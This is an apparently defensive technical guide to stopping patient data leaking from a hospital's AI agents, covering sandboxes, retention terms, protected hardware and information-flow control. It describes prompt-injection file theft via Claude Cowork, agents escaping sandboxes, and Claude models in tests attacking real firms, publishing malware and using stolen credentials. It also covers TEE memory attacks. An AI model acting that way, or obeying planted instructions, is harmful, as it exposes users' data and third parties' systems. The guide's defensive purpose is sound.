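Other Microsoft cloud products also used the host's service. In June, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* rated the flaw critical, with a CVSS score of 8.8, and listed it as not exploited. Companies that ran their own containers on the affected service had to install an update. Later that summer, the ReLeak researchers reported that they had sent data directly out of Copilot's interpreter despite the repair.

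### A permitted site and an attacker's account

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The code can connect only to a short list of sites. The list is meant to protect users against data theft through planted instructions, as Willison noted in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026). It includes Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude, because Cowork can't work without it.

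Anyone can open an Anthropic account, and the API accepts file uploads to any account. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, hidden text in a document got Claude to use the attacker's access key to upload a loan estimate with partial Social Security numbers to the attacker's account. Cowork didn't ask the user to approve anything. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model, but PromptArmor also extracted customer records through Opus 4.5, which resists planted instructions better.

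The flaw was still open when Cowork came out, although Anthropic had known about it for months. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how Rehberger reported it in Claude's chat product on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as outside its rules, then corrected itself five days later. The chat product's default network setting was called "Package managers only", which a user could easily take to mean that no private file could leave the sandbox.

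Rehberger had suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account, and Anthropic's eventual fix does this. A proxy inside the virtual machine lets a request through to the API only if it carries the access token issued for that session. The check has to happen there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish between an upload from Cowork and an upload by any other customer. Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that lets the agent use all of the site's functions.

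The hospital would need a similar rule if its sandbox saved files to a commercial storage service. The sandbox should be able to reach only the hospital's account, or an attacker could open their own account on the service and receive files there.

The software that enforces the list can also fail. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, October 2026) reported that the security startup AIR found such a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used tool for running code. By exploiting the way the filter handled digital certificates, an agent could send data to sites that weren't on the list.

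### Test environments with a live connection

A sandbox can leak without anyone finding a flaw in it if its internet connection is left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, and Anthropic believed this, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. An earlier report, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

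One test used a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Claude attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, including one at a security company, whose credentials Claude then stole and used.

The test machines had no access to Anthropic's customer data, so this was not the kind of leak the hospital fears, but it does show how long an open connection can go unnoticed. The earliest of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't start looking until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three victims it then knew of, and neither had noticed anything.

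Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, but later discovered that it had left out some runs with internet access, including the January one. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

Anthropic acknowledges that checking every path to the internet before the tests, or watching the logs during them, could have exposed the mistake sooner. The statement in the prompt may have made things worse, because models given it tended to explain away signs that they were online. Anthropic has since hardened its test environments and set requirements for outside partners, among other changes (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

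Monitoring also has limits if nobody can act on an alarm quickly. At the end of September, Antipov (2026), in *Агент OpenAI сам нашёл дыру в песочнице и вышел во внешний интернет*, reported that an OpenAI agent had found a gap in its sandbox and reached the internet. The alarm went off quickly, but stopping the agent took another two and a half hours. An agent with access to patient files could send out many of them in that time.

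### Listing what a sandbox depends on

Anthropic concludes from its own failures that the newest, custom-built parts of a sandbox are the weakest. The virtual machines and containers in its products had survived years of attacks and held up well, but the proxy Anthropic wrote itself let files through. Being wary of custom parts is good advice, but it wouldn't have prevented the other leaks, because name lookups are much older than AI agents and OpenAI's package server was a commercial product.

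A better rule is to list every service the sandbox depends on and treat each one as egress. For each service, the hospital has to find out whether code in the sandbox can influence what the service sends, and who could receive it. If the hospital ran its own sandbox for analysing blood tests, the list might look like this:

| What the sandbox depends on | How data could get out | What the hospital should do |
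|---|---|---|
| Name server | In a name that it forwards | Resolve internal names only |
| File storage | In a web address it fetches, or in someone else's account | Copy only between fixed folders in the hospital's account |
| Package mirror | Through the mirror's other connections | Block connections from the mirror to other machines |
| Model server | In a request made with someone else's key | Accept only the sandbox's own token |
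| Log server | In copies sent to a monitoring company | Keep the logs inside the boundary |
| Host machine | Through the host's own connection | Remove the host's route to the internet as well |
| Shared folders | Through a program that loads a file | Treat every file from the sandbox as untrusted |

The hospital shouldn't compile the list from design documents alone. Lahav found the host's service by examining what code in the sandbox could reach, and at first couldn't tell what the service was for. Anthropic's documents wouldn't have helped either, since both companies involved thought the test machines were offline.

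Running sandboxes also need monitoring, and isolation makes this harder. Companies that tried Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve a record of events afterwards, but acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

If the hospital rents a sandbox, it can't inspect most of these services and has to rely on the vendor's description, which in AWS's case was wrong. AWS also offers a mode in which the sandbox runs on a private network that the customer configures. This takes more work, but it lets the hospital write its own rules for which connections and name lookups to allow.

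## Where the model itself runs

If the model runs on another company's servers, the hospital's network controls have to leave one connection open to reach it. A hosted model normally keeps nothing between calls, so the harness sends it the whole context at every step. If a patient's record is 30,000 words long and the agent takes 20 more steps after opening it, the harness sends the record 20 times, or 600,000 words, to write one letter. An attacker who hides a stolen name in a web address sends out far less data. For most agents, ordinary traffic to the model is the largest egress.

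### Who can read a prompt

The hospital has four main ways to run its model. They differ in who could technically read a prompt, whatever the contract permits.

| Arrangement | Who could read the prompt | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | The model company and possibly the company whose servers it rents | Contracts and the provider's access controls |
| Private endpoint in the hospital's cloud | The cloud company, and in some cases the model company | Contracts and the cloud company's access controls |
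| Model inside a trusted execution environment | The program that runs the model, and anyone who can defeat the hardware | Encryption and isolation by the processor |
| Open-weight model on the hospital's own machines | The hospital's own administrators | The hospital's own controls |

With a private endpoint, the hospital reaches the model over a private connection from its own cloud account, so the prompts don't cross the public internet. But as with a public API, the provider's software has to decrypt a prompt before the model can process it. The provider could therefore read or copy the prompt, and the hospital relies on the provider's promise not to.

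### Retention terms and their exceptions

Most of these promises are about storage. Anthropic's *API and data retention* shows that even a zero data retention agreement doesn't cover everything an agent might use.

| Feature | What happens to the data | Covered by zero retention? | Allowed in the health-data setting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | Anthropic stores nothing after the reply | Yes | Yes |
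| Prompt caching, which saves reprocessing a repeated context | A processed form stays in memory until it expires | Yes | Yes |
| Fetching a web page | The site may keep the address | Yes, but not for the site | No |
| Batch processing | Anthropic keeps it for 29 days | No | No |
| Code execution | Anthropic keeps it for up to 30 days | No | No |
| File storage | Anthropic keeps it until it expires or the customer deletes it | No | No |

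A developer can accidentally make a request that the agreement doesn't cover. Anthropic's API accepts requests that use an excluded feature, and that feature's storage rules then apply. If the hospital's developer switched on code execution to analyse blood tests, Anthropic could keep patient data for a month.

The health-data setting is for customers covered by HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy. For most of the excluded features, the API returns an error if a request uses one. That suits a hospital better, because nobody has to remember which features those are. However, the setting doesn't require immediate deletion.

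Even with zero retention, Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag it. A hospital's questions about overdoses or infectious diseases could conceivably trigger such a flag. Anthropic also keeps the results of the classifiers that check messages for misuse.

Anthropic may also keep data when the law requires it. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. A court can therefore override a provider's retention period. Zero retention gives better protection, because a provider can't hand over prompts it never stored.

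The strongest models have had stricter rules. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required the company to keep prompts and replies for 30 days on every platform, even for customers with zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some kinds of misuse can be detected only by looking across many requests.

Customers objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement for its Mythos and Fable models. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that companies found it hard to use these models with sensitive information, and that OpenAI had already adopted zero retention. On 1 September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Eligible customers could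 have zero retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported that business customers could now keep prompts and replies on their own servers.

Willing's headline exaggerates, because 30 days is still the default for these models, including Fable 5.2. The temporary exception covers only a customer's internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. Under the new system, there would still be a stored copy, which the hospital would hold and have to protect as carefully as the patient records.

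### Which company is behind the endpoint

A private endpoint doesn't always keep data from the company that developed the model. Claude is available through several clouds, and the company that processes the data depends on which service the customer buys. Amazon processes it on Amazon Bedrock, but Anthropic processes it on Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service that a customer could easily confuse with Bedrock. Google also offers two versions, one managed by Google and one by Anthropic. In Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic processes the data even though the customer buys the service from Microsoft.

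The terms for a single service can also change. According to AWS's documentation in June 2026, customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock had to agree to share data with the model's provider. Under Anthropic's newer terms, the retained data stays in the cloud company's environment. A hospital that had chosen Bedrock to keep its prompts away from Anthropic would have needed to check the data-sharing setting for each new model.

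Some products send data to a second company, as when Salesforce's assistant sends prompts to an outside model. *MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for agents that encrypts notes so that even the cloud company storing them can't read them. The prototype can use either a small local model or Google's Gemini through its API. With Gemini, any note the model needs to read would leave the protected system and go to Google.

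Apple has a similar problem on a larger scale. NVIDIA announced that Apple's assistant would use models that Apple and Google built with Gemini technology, and that these would run on NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud. Apple relies on protected hardware, as part of a system called Private Cloud Compute, to keep Google from reading the requests.

A hospital that buys an assistant should therefore ask which companies' software handles the prompt in readable form, because they may include companies other than the one named on the contract.

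### How protected hardware works

A trusted execution environment is a processor mode that encrypts a program's memory and isolates it from the machine's owner. Normally, a cloud company's hypervisor, the software that runs its customers' virtual machines, can read all of those machines' memory, but a trusted execution environment prevents this.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes AMD's version. The customer has to trust the processor chip and the software inside the virtual machine, but not the memory modules, the attached devices or the hypervisor. The chip encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. A small security processor on the same chip manages the keys. The chip also checks a table that records which virtual machine owns each piece of memory, so the hypervisor can't swap one piece for another undetected. Intel's equivalent is TDX.

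Large language models need graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to extend to them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Intel's and NVIDIA's protections work together. For the hospital, a request would go through these steps:

1. The main processor starts a virtual machine in encrypted memory, and the GPU starts in its own protected mode.
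2. Both chips issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running. The hospital's software checks both statements.
3. The GPU releases its session keys only if the checks succeed.
4. The hospital encrypts the prompt so that only the protected virtual machine can read it.
5. The prompt travels to the GPU over an encrypted link, and the model's reply returns the same way.

The protection covers the prompt, the reply, the model's intermediate calculations and its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Older hardware protects less. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or the fast links between GPUs, but the newer B100 encrypts both. A large model has to run on several GPUs at once, so a hospital that rents protected hardware should check which generation it is getting.

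Google Cloud rents out virtual machines of this kind, and the slowdown can be modest. Zhou and colleagues measured less than 20% for their memory system on AMD processors.

The hardware doesn't check what the program does with the data. If the program writes every prompt to a log and sends the log to a monitoring company, the encryption doesn't keep those prompts private. So the hospital has to know what the attested program does, and the program needs the same limits on outgoing connections as any other part of the system.

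### Google's Private AI Compute

Google uses this approach for features that need a larger model than a phone can run. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google promises that nobody but the user, not even Google itself, can access the data. It lists two early uses on Pixel phones: Magic Cue, which offers timely suggestions, and summaries of voice recordings.

The phone first checks that it is talking to an approved server, then opens an encrypted connection. Relays run by other companies hide the phone's internet address, and an anonymous token shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user. An attacker inside Google would therefore have trouble finding a particular person's requests. The server that receives the request runs in AMD's protected mode. It passes the request to machines with Google's AI chips (TPUs) after the two sides check each other's software.

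Google has also closed the maintenance routes that leak data in many systems. Its staff can't log in to the machines that process requests, even in an emergency. Logs, monitoring and memory dumps from crashed programs are "no egress" by default, with specific exceptions. The system discards the user's data when the session ends, and any usage statistics Google receives are anonymous totals.

This is close to a zero-egress architecture with a boundary around the user's phone and the protected servers. Outsiders can check only part of it. NCC Group, an outside firm, reviewed the design, and Google publishes digital fingerprints of the programs it runs. But the servers check each other's software against Google's internal list, and in the first release outside experts couldn't inspect the evidence from those checks. Google planned to allow that later.

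Users also have to take more on trust with the TPUs than with the AMD processors. Google describes the TPUs' protection only as "comparable to a typical TEE", and it designs the chips, writes the software and owns the buildings. Users get much better protection than an ordinary cloud service offers, but they still depend on Google for much of the proof that it works.

### Attacks on the hardware

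Protected hardware is supposed to keep data safe from the company that runs the machine. But that company's staff can open the case, and since 2025 researchers have shown several ways to exploit this physical access.

| Attack | Disclosed | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, WireTap | Autumn 2025 | A device on the memory of an older server (DDR4) | Secrets from protected memory |
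| TEE.fail | October 2025 | A device on the memory of a newer server (DDR5), for under $1,000 | Keys, including some that sign attestations |
| DDRop | September 2026 | A $159 device, one brief visit and control of the host's software | Access to protected memory and forged attestations on Intel TDX |
| Mior | September 2026 | Control of the host's software, with no visit | Access to protected memory and forged attestations on AMD SEV-SNP |

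The physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. TEE.fail's interposer records the encrypted data as it passes. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way current processors encrypt memory:

ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, data)

Nothing in this formula changes over time, so if a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice. An attacker can collect these repetitions and build a dictionary that links ciphertexts to their contents. An earlier Intel design for personal computers avoided this by changing an input to the encryption with every write.

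The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail extracted signing keys from fully updated machines that Intel's system rated as trusted. The keys made it possible to run AI workloads on unprotected NVIDIA hardware while presenting valid proof that it was protected. This is more worrying for a hospital than a break-in at one server, because an attacker could extract a key from their own server and use it to vouch for a machine that records every prompt.

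In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploited a different weakness. The encryption doesn't show whether data is current, so old data still decrypts correctly. Their interposer drops selected writes, and the processor reads the old contents as if they were new. On Intel TDX, this let them take over the tables that control access to memory. In Intel's default mode, they could switch another customer's virtual machine into a debugging state, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and copy its memory in readable form. Intel's stronger mode stops that, but an attacker can still forge the attestation of a virtual machine they started themselves.

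Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and slowed the memory down, which made them easier to notice. The new one works at full speed and takes minutes to install. After that, the attack needs only software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a technician could install it, someone could fit it while the server is in transit, or the authorities could demand access.

The chip makers don't plan to stop such attacks. After TEE.fail, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) stated that the company planned no mitigations because physical attacks were outside its product's scope. Intel (2025) also said physical attacks were out of scope.

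*TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centres resist physical attacks better. An ordinary thief is unlikely to reach the memory slots of a Google server. But if the hospital relies on the guards, it is relying on the cloud company again, and the hardware was supposed to make that unnecessary.

*Mior* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't require physical access. Malicious host software redirects memory traffic while an AMD processor is starting up, so the processor never sets up some of its protections. The hypervisor can then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory. In a well-run cloud, only the cloud company's administrators or someone who had broken into its systems could do this, but those are the people the protection is meant to guard against. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers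 have also found that an attacker can divert an attested connection to a different machine without the user's knowledge.

Protected hardware still makes spying much harder. A curious employee with an administrator's password can't simply open a log of prompts, and a mistake in the storage settings doesn't expose readable data. It is a weaker defence against a cloud company or government that is determined to read a particular hospital's data.

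### What an eavesdropper learns from encrypted traffic

An outsider who can't decrypt anything may still learn what a conversation is about. Most chat services stream their replies, sending each word or part of a word (a token) as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text but hardly changes its length:

size of encrypted message = size of text + a constant

An internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can see the sizes of the messages and the pauses between them. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this pattern reveals the topic of the user's question.

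The researchers chose one topic, the legality of money laundering, and wrote 100 versions of a question about it. They put each version to a model 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted replies. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from packet sizes and timings alone, and tested them on versions of the question held out of training. They repeated this for 28 models from the main providers.

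The main score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. (The paper's text puts these 17 above 98%, but its table doesn't support that.) The attack was less effective against Google's Gemini models, with scores between 82% and 84%, and Amazon's Nova models, with scores between 71% and 78%.

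A real eavesdropper would have to find a few relevant conversations among many others. McDonald and Bar Or estimated how well the classifier would do this if one conversation in 10,000 were relevant. For 17 models, it could find a fifth of the relevant conversations with no false alarms (100% precision).

That figure is fragile. With R for recall and F for the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, precision at this ratio is:

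precision = R ÷ (R + 10,000 × F)

The paper's numbers are consistent with a test set of about 2,340 unrelated conversations. A single false alarm among them would mean about 4.3 false alarms for each relevant conversation in the full traffic, and precision at 20% recall would fall from 100% to about 4.5%. So the test was too small to show that an eavesdropper could search a whole country's traffic without accusing innocent people. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about these estimates. But they found that the attack improved with more training data, and an eavesdropper who watches one person over many conversations would have more data to use.

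An eavesdropper could learn which of the hospital's doctors is asking about a particular disease. The eavesdropper would first have to train a classifier for that disease and that model, and would not get the patient's name.

The researchers tested three defences:

| Defence | How it works | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
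| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Extra packets | Inserts fake messages at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% |

These results are for GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. Batching worked much better for most other models tested. The fake messages doubled or tripled the traffic.

OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random length to each streamed message. Other providers declined to act or never answered. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes the attack impractical for now, although a score of 92.9% is still far better than guessing, and a better classifier might regain some of the score lost to padding.

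The hospital can also reduce the leak itself by having the harness request the whole reply at once, since a referral letter doesn't have to appear word by word. An eavesdropper would then see only the reply's total size and how long it took. Protected hardware doesn't help here because the eavesdropper is watching the connection, not the server.

### Open-weight models on the hospital's own machines

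Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. If the hospital runs it on its own servers, the prompts never leave the boundary, and the hospital doesn't need to rely on retention terms or protected hardware to keep an outside company from reading them. In exchange, the hospital gives up some capability.

That loss is now fairly small. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on an index that combines many tests.

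| Model | Weights available? | Score | How long ago a closed model first matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | Yes | 337 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (United States) | Yes | 323 | 177 days |

The lag grows until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, so the companies' private models may be further ahead.

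Other measures show a somewhat larger gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in May that the best open models had trailed by four months on average since January, and in October that they were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. On another index, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. A few months' delay matters little for summarising records and drafting letters, which models could already do well. None of these indexes measures how well a model resists planted instructions, so the hospital would have to test that separately.

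Hardware is a bigger obstacle. The memory needed for a model's weights is roughly:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at four bits each the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, not counting the memory needed for context. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size, according to 송 (2026), in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends running Kimi K3 on eight NVIDIA B300 or eight AMD MI355X GPUs. A user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running it on 16 older GPUs. The hosting company Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more GPUs for a service with many users.

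Spheron (2026), which rents out GPUs, listed eight B300s at $53.92 an hour in November, or about $472,000 for a year of continuous use. The owner of a rented machine could read the hospital's prompts unless the hospital also used protected hardware, so renting puts the hospital back in the third or second row of the first table.

Smaller models are much cheaper to run. Google's Gemma 4 26B, for example, has about 14 gigabytes of weights and fits on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card, according to GMI Cloud. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards caught up with the best models within a year. For letters and summaries, the hospital could start with a model of this size and buy more hardware only if the doctors found the results inadequate.

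The hospital would still have to treat the downloaded model as untrusted. vLLM's recommended command for Kimi K3 includes an option that lets the server run code supplied with the model, so the model server needs the same network isolation as the rest of the system. The hospital should also remove any setting that falls back to a hosted model when the local one is overloaded. In Zhan and colleagues' test, home devices sent their sensor data to a cloud model through this kind of fallback.

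Running the model locally does not prevent leaks through tools. Zhang and Pei built their hidden triggers into open models of the kind a hospital might download. If the agent can still fetch web pages, a planted instruction works just as well when the model runs on the hospital's own servers.

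## Tracking sensitive data inside the agent and releasing results

Running the model in-house keeps the prompts inside the boundary, but the referral letter still has to reach the cardiologist. So far, a doctor has sent each letter from a separate mail program. If the hospital wants the agent to send letters itself, it needs a way to let the right letters out and block everything else. Network rules aren't enough, because they control where a message goes but not whose data it contains. The hospital can add information-flow control, in which software labels data by sensitivity and origin, and ordinary code checks the labels before anything leaves.

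### Noninterference

The strictest standard for such a system is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined in *Security Policies and Security Models* for a computer that several groups of people share. For example, doctors using the computer don't interfere with an outsider if the outsider would see exactly the same output with all the doctors' commands deleted from the computer's history.

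For secret data, the condition is usually written like this:

view(p, s₁) = view(p, s₂)

The view is everything an outsider can observe. The equation has to hold for every public input p and every pair of secret inputs s₁ and s₂, so changing only the secrets must never change what the outsider sees. An agent that looks up a patient's drugs on a public website fails this test, because two patients with different drugs would cause different lookups even if the agent never sent a name.

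A referral letter also fails, because its text has to depend on the patient's record. A useful agent therefore needs a controlled exception. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives the example of a "downgrader", a trusted component that is the only route for information from Top Secret to Confidential. In the hospital, this could be the doctor who approves each letter. Rushby's mathematics can be used to prove that every flow goes through the downgrader, but not to decide what the downgrader should let through, which is usually the harder question.

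### Labels and the check before a tool call

Nobody can test an agent with every possible patient record, so practical systems track labels instead. A confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records whether an attacker could have influenced it. *SPA* (2026) traces confidentiality labels to the Bell–LaPadula model, which also explains why the hospital's data diode points inward. Integrity labels come from a similar model by Biba, in which untrusted data must not influence actions that require trusted data.

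Suppose a doctor asks the agent to refer the woman with dementia to a cardiologist. An attacker has planted an instruction in the scanned report from the clinic abroad to send her file to an outside address. The labels might look like this:

| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's request | Yes | Doctor, nurse, cardiologist |
| The hospital's own notes | Yes | Doctor, nurse, cardiologist |
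| The scanned report | No | Doctor, cardiologist, clinic abroad |
| A letter based on all of these | No | Doctor, cardiologist |

The last row follows from the others. A mixture is trusted only if all its sources are, and only someone who may read every source may read the result:

readers(letter) = readers(request) ∩ readers(notes) ∩ readers(report)

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two checks that code can run before a tool call:

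- **Trusted action:** untrusted data has not influenced the decision to make the call.
- **Permitted flow:** every recipient may read the data that the call would send.

If the planted instruction works, the model writes a call that sends the file to the attacker. The call fails both checks, because the model has read the untrusted report and the attacker is not on the list of readers. The harness blocks the call no matter how convincing the planted text was.

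The proper letter to the cardiologist passes the permitted-flow check but fails the trusted-action check, because the report is still in the model's context. The hospital has to decide whether a message must pass both checks or just one. If one is enough, the letter can be sent. Requiring only one check also lets a doctor deliberately send data to someone new, as long as no untrusted text influenced the decision. Security researchers call this robust declassification, because an attacker can't trigger the exception.

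However, the one-check rule does not protect against the agent's own mistakes. If the model picks the wrong address without reading anything untrusted, it passes the trusted-action check and the letter goes to a stranger. For patient data, the hospital should always require a permitted flow and have the doctor add any new recipient to the list. It can require both checks only if the agent can write the letter while keeping the report out of the context of the model that chooses the tool calls. CaMeL and FIDES keep sensitive data out of that context in different ways.

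### CaMeL: a plan written before the agent reads anything

Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL in 2025. It builds on an idea that Willison had proposed two years earlier, which is to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how the parts work together. For the referral letter, the steps would be:

1. The planning model reads the doctor's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program opens the notes and the report, gets a draft letter and sends it to the cardiologist.
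2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. The interpreter gives the notes and the report to the reading model, which has no tools. This model writes the draft.
4. The interpreter stores the draft in a variable, with tags that record its sources and permitted readers.
5. Before the program sends the letter, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its inputs and their tags. The policy either allows the call or refuses it.

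The planted instruction reaches only the reading model, which can't send anything. The instruction can still make the letter inaccurate, but it can't change the recipient or add a step to the program.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL against 105 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads. Every attack failed, even with the policies switched off, so separating the two models was enough to stop these attacks. The policies add protection against a program that would send data to the wrong reader.

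However, switching on the policies halves CaMeL's success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). CaMeL also can't change its plan in response to what it reads. If the doctor asked it to arrange whatever the clinic's report recommends, the plan would have to come from the report, which the planning model never sees.

Garby and colleagues also found two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL updates a variable's label when the program changes the variable, but a program can also convey a secret by leaving a variable unchanged, and CaMeL doesn't track this. The second gap is that the software around the interpreter retries a program after a policy blocks it. Whether the policy blocks the program can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

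The LLMbda system has a computer-checked proof that it enforces a form of noninterference, though the proof doesn't rule out leaks through whether a program finishes. On the banking tasks, an agent built with LLMbda did about as well as CaMeL without its policies, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

### FIDES: a planner that tracks labels

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time like an ordinary agent. The harness labels the model's context by how trusted and how secret it is. If adding part of a tool result would make the context less trusted or more secret, the harness stores that part in memory and shows the model only a variable name. The model can pass the name to another tool, and the harness fills in the contents, so the model can forward the clinic's report without reading it.

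Sometimes the model's next step depends on what a variable contains. The model can open the variable, but then the context takes on the variable's label and later calls may fail the checks. It can also query a separate model that has no tools about the contents. The harness can limit that model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a list, and record this limit in the answer's label. A policy could then let a yes-or-no answer from the clinic's report influence the next step, but not free text. An attacker who controls the report could still cause a wrong answer, but could not dictate the text of an email.

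Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks using GPT-4o. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either. The checks therefore provide the security guarantee, and the hidden variables let the agent complete more tasks with the checks on.

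| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse on travel because hiding untrusted text brought little benefit there and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. The policies let most travel tools run even after the agent has read untrusted text. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Its average lead over an ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

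The test is better evidence about planted instructions than about secrecy. The researchers hid only untrusted data, not confidential data, and did not use the restricted answers. They also marked a field as untrusted if an attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a hospital would have to work out which fields an attacker could reach. Like CaMeL, FIDES assumes that tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, so the hospital would still have to vet every tool it installs.

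FIDES also enforces explicit secrecy, a weaker guarantee than noninterference. This stops the agent from copying secret data to an outsider but not from acting on it in ways an outsider can see. If the agent contacts a dialysis clinic only about patients with kidney failure, the contact alone reveals the diagnosis. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because it would bar an agent that had read anything secret from almost every tool whose effects an outsider can see.

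### Spreading labels and lost tasks

Labels get stricter as an agent works, which researchers call label creep. If a doctor discusses three patients with the agent in one session, anything the agent writes afterwards can go only to people allowed to read all three records. If that is only the doctor, the agent can no longer send a cardiologist a letter about the first patient.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured label creep in simulated groups of agents. Group size and the distribution of tools among agents strongly affected how far labels spread, but design choices could not prevent the problem entirely. Starting a new session for each patient would solve much of the problem for the hospital, but someone would still need to authorise the release of a letter that combines several restricted sources.

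Another remedy is to drop labels that don't matter. If the agent has read ten documents but used only two for a letter, the other eight shouldn't restrict who receives it. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced each tool call. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed a necessary label in 3.9% of episodes. When a label is missed, the later check treats the data as safe to send, so that rate is too high for patient records.

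The other common objection is that protected agents complete fewer tasks. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) cite losses of up to 30% on AgentDojo, but argue that the usual comparison is unfair because the protected agent works alone, while the unprotected one would, in practice, need a person to approve every important action.

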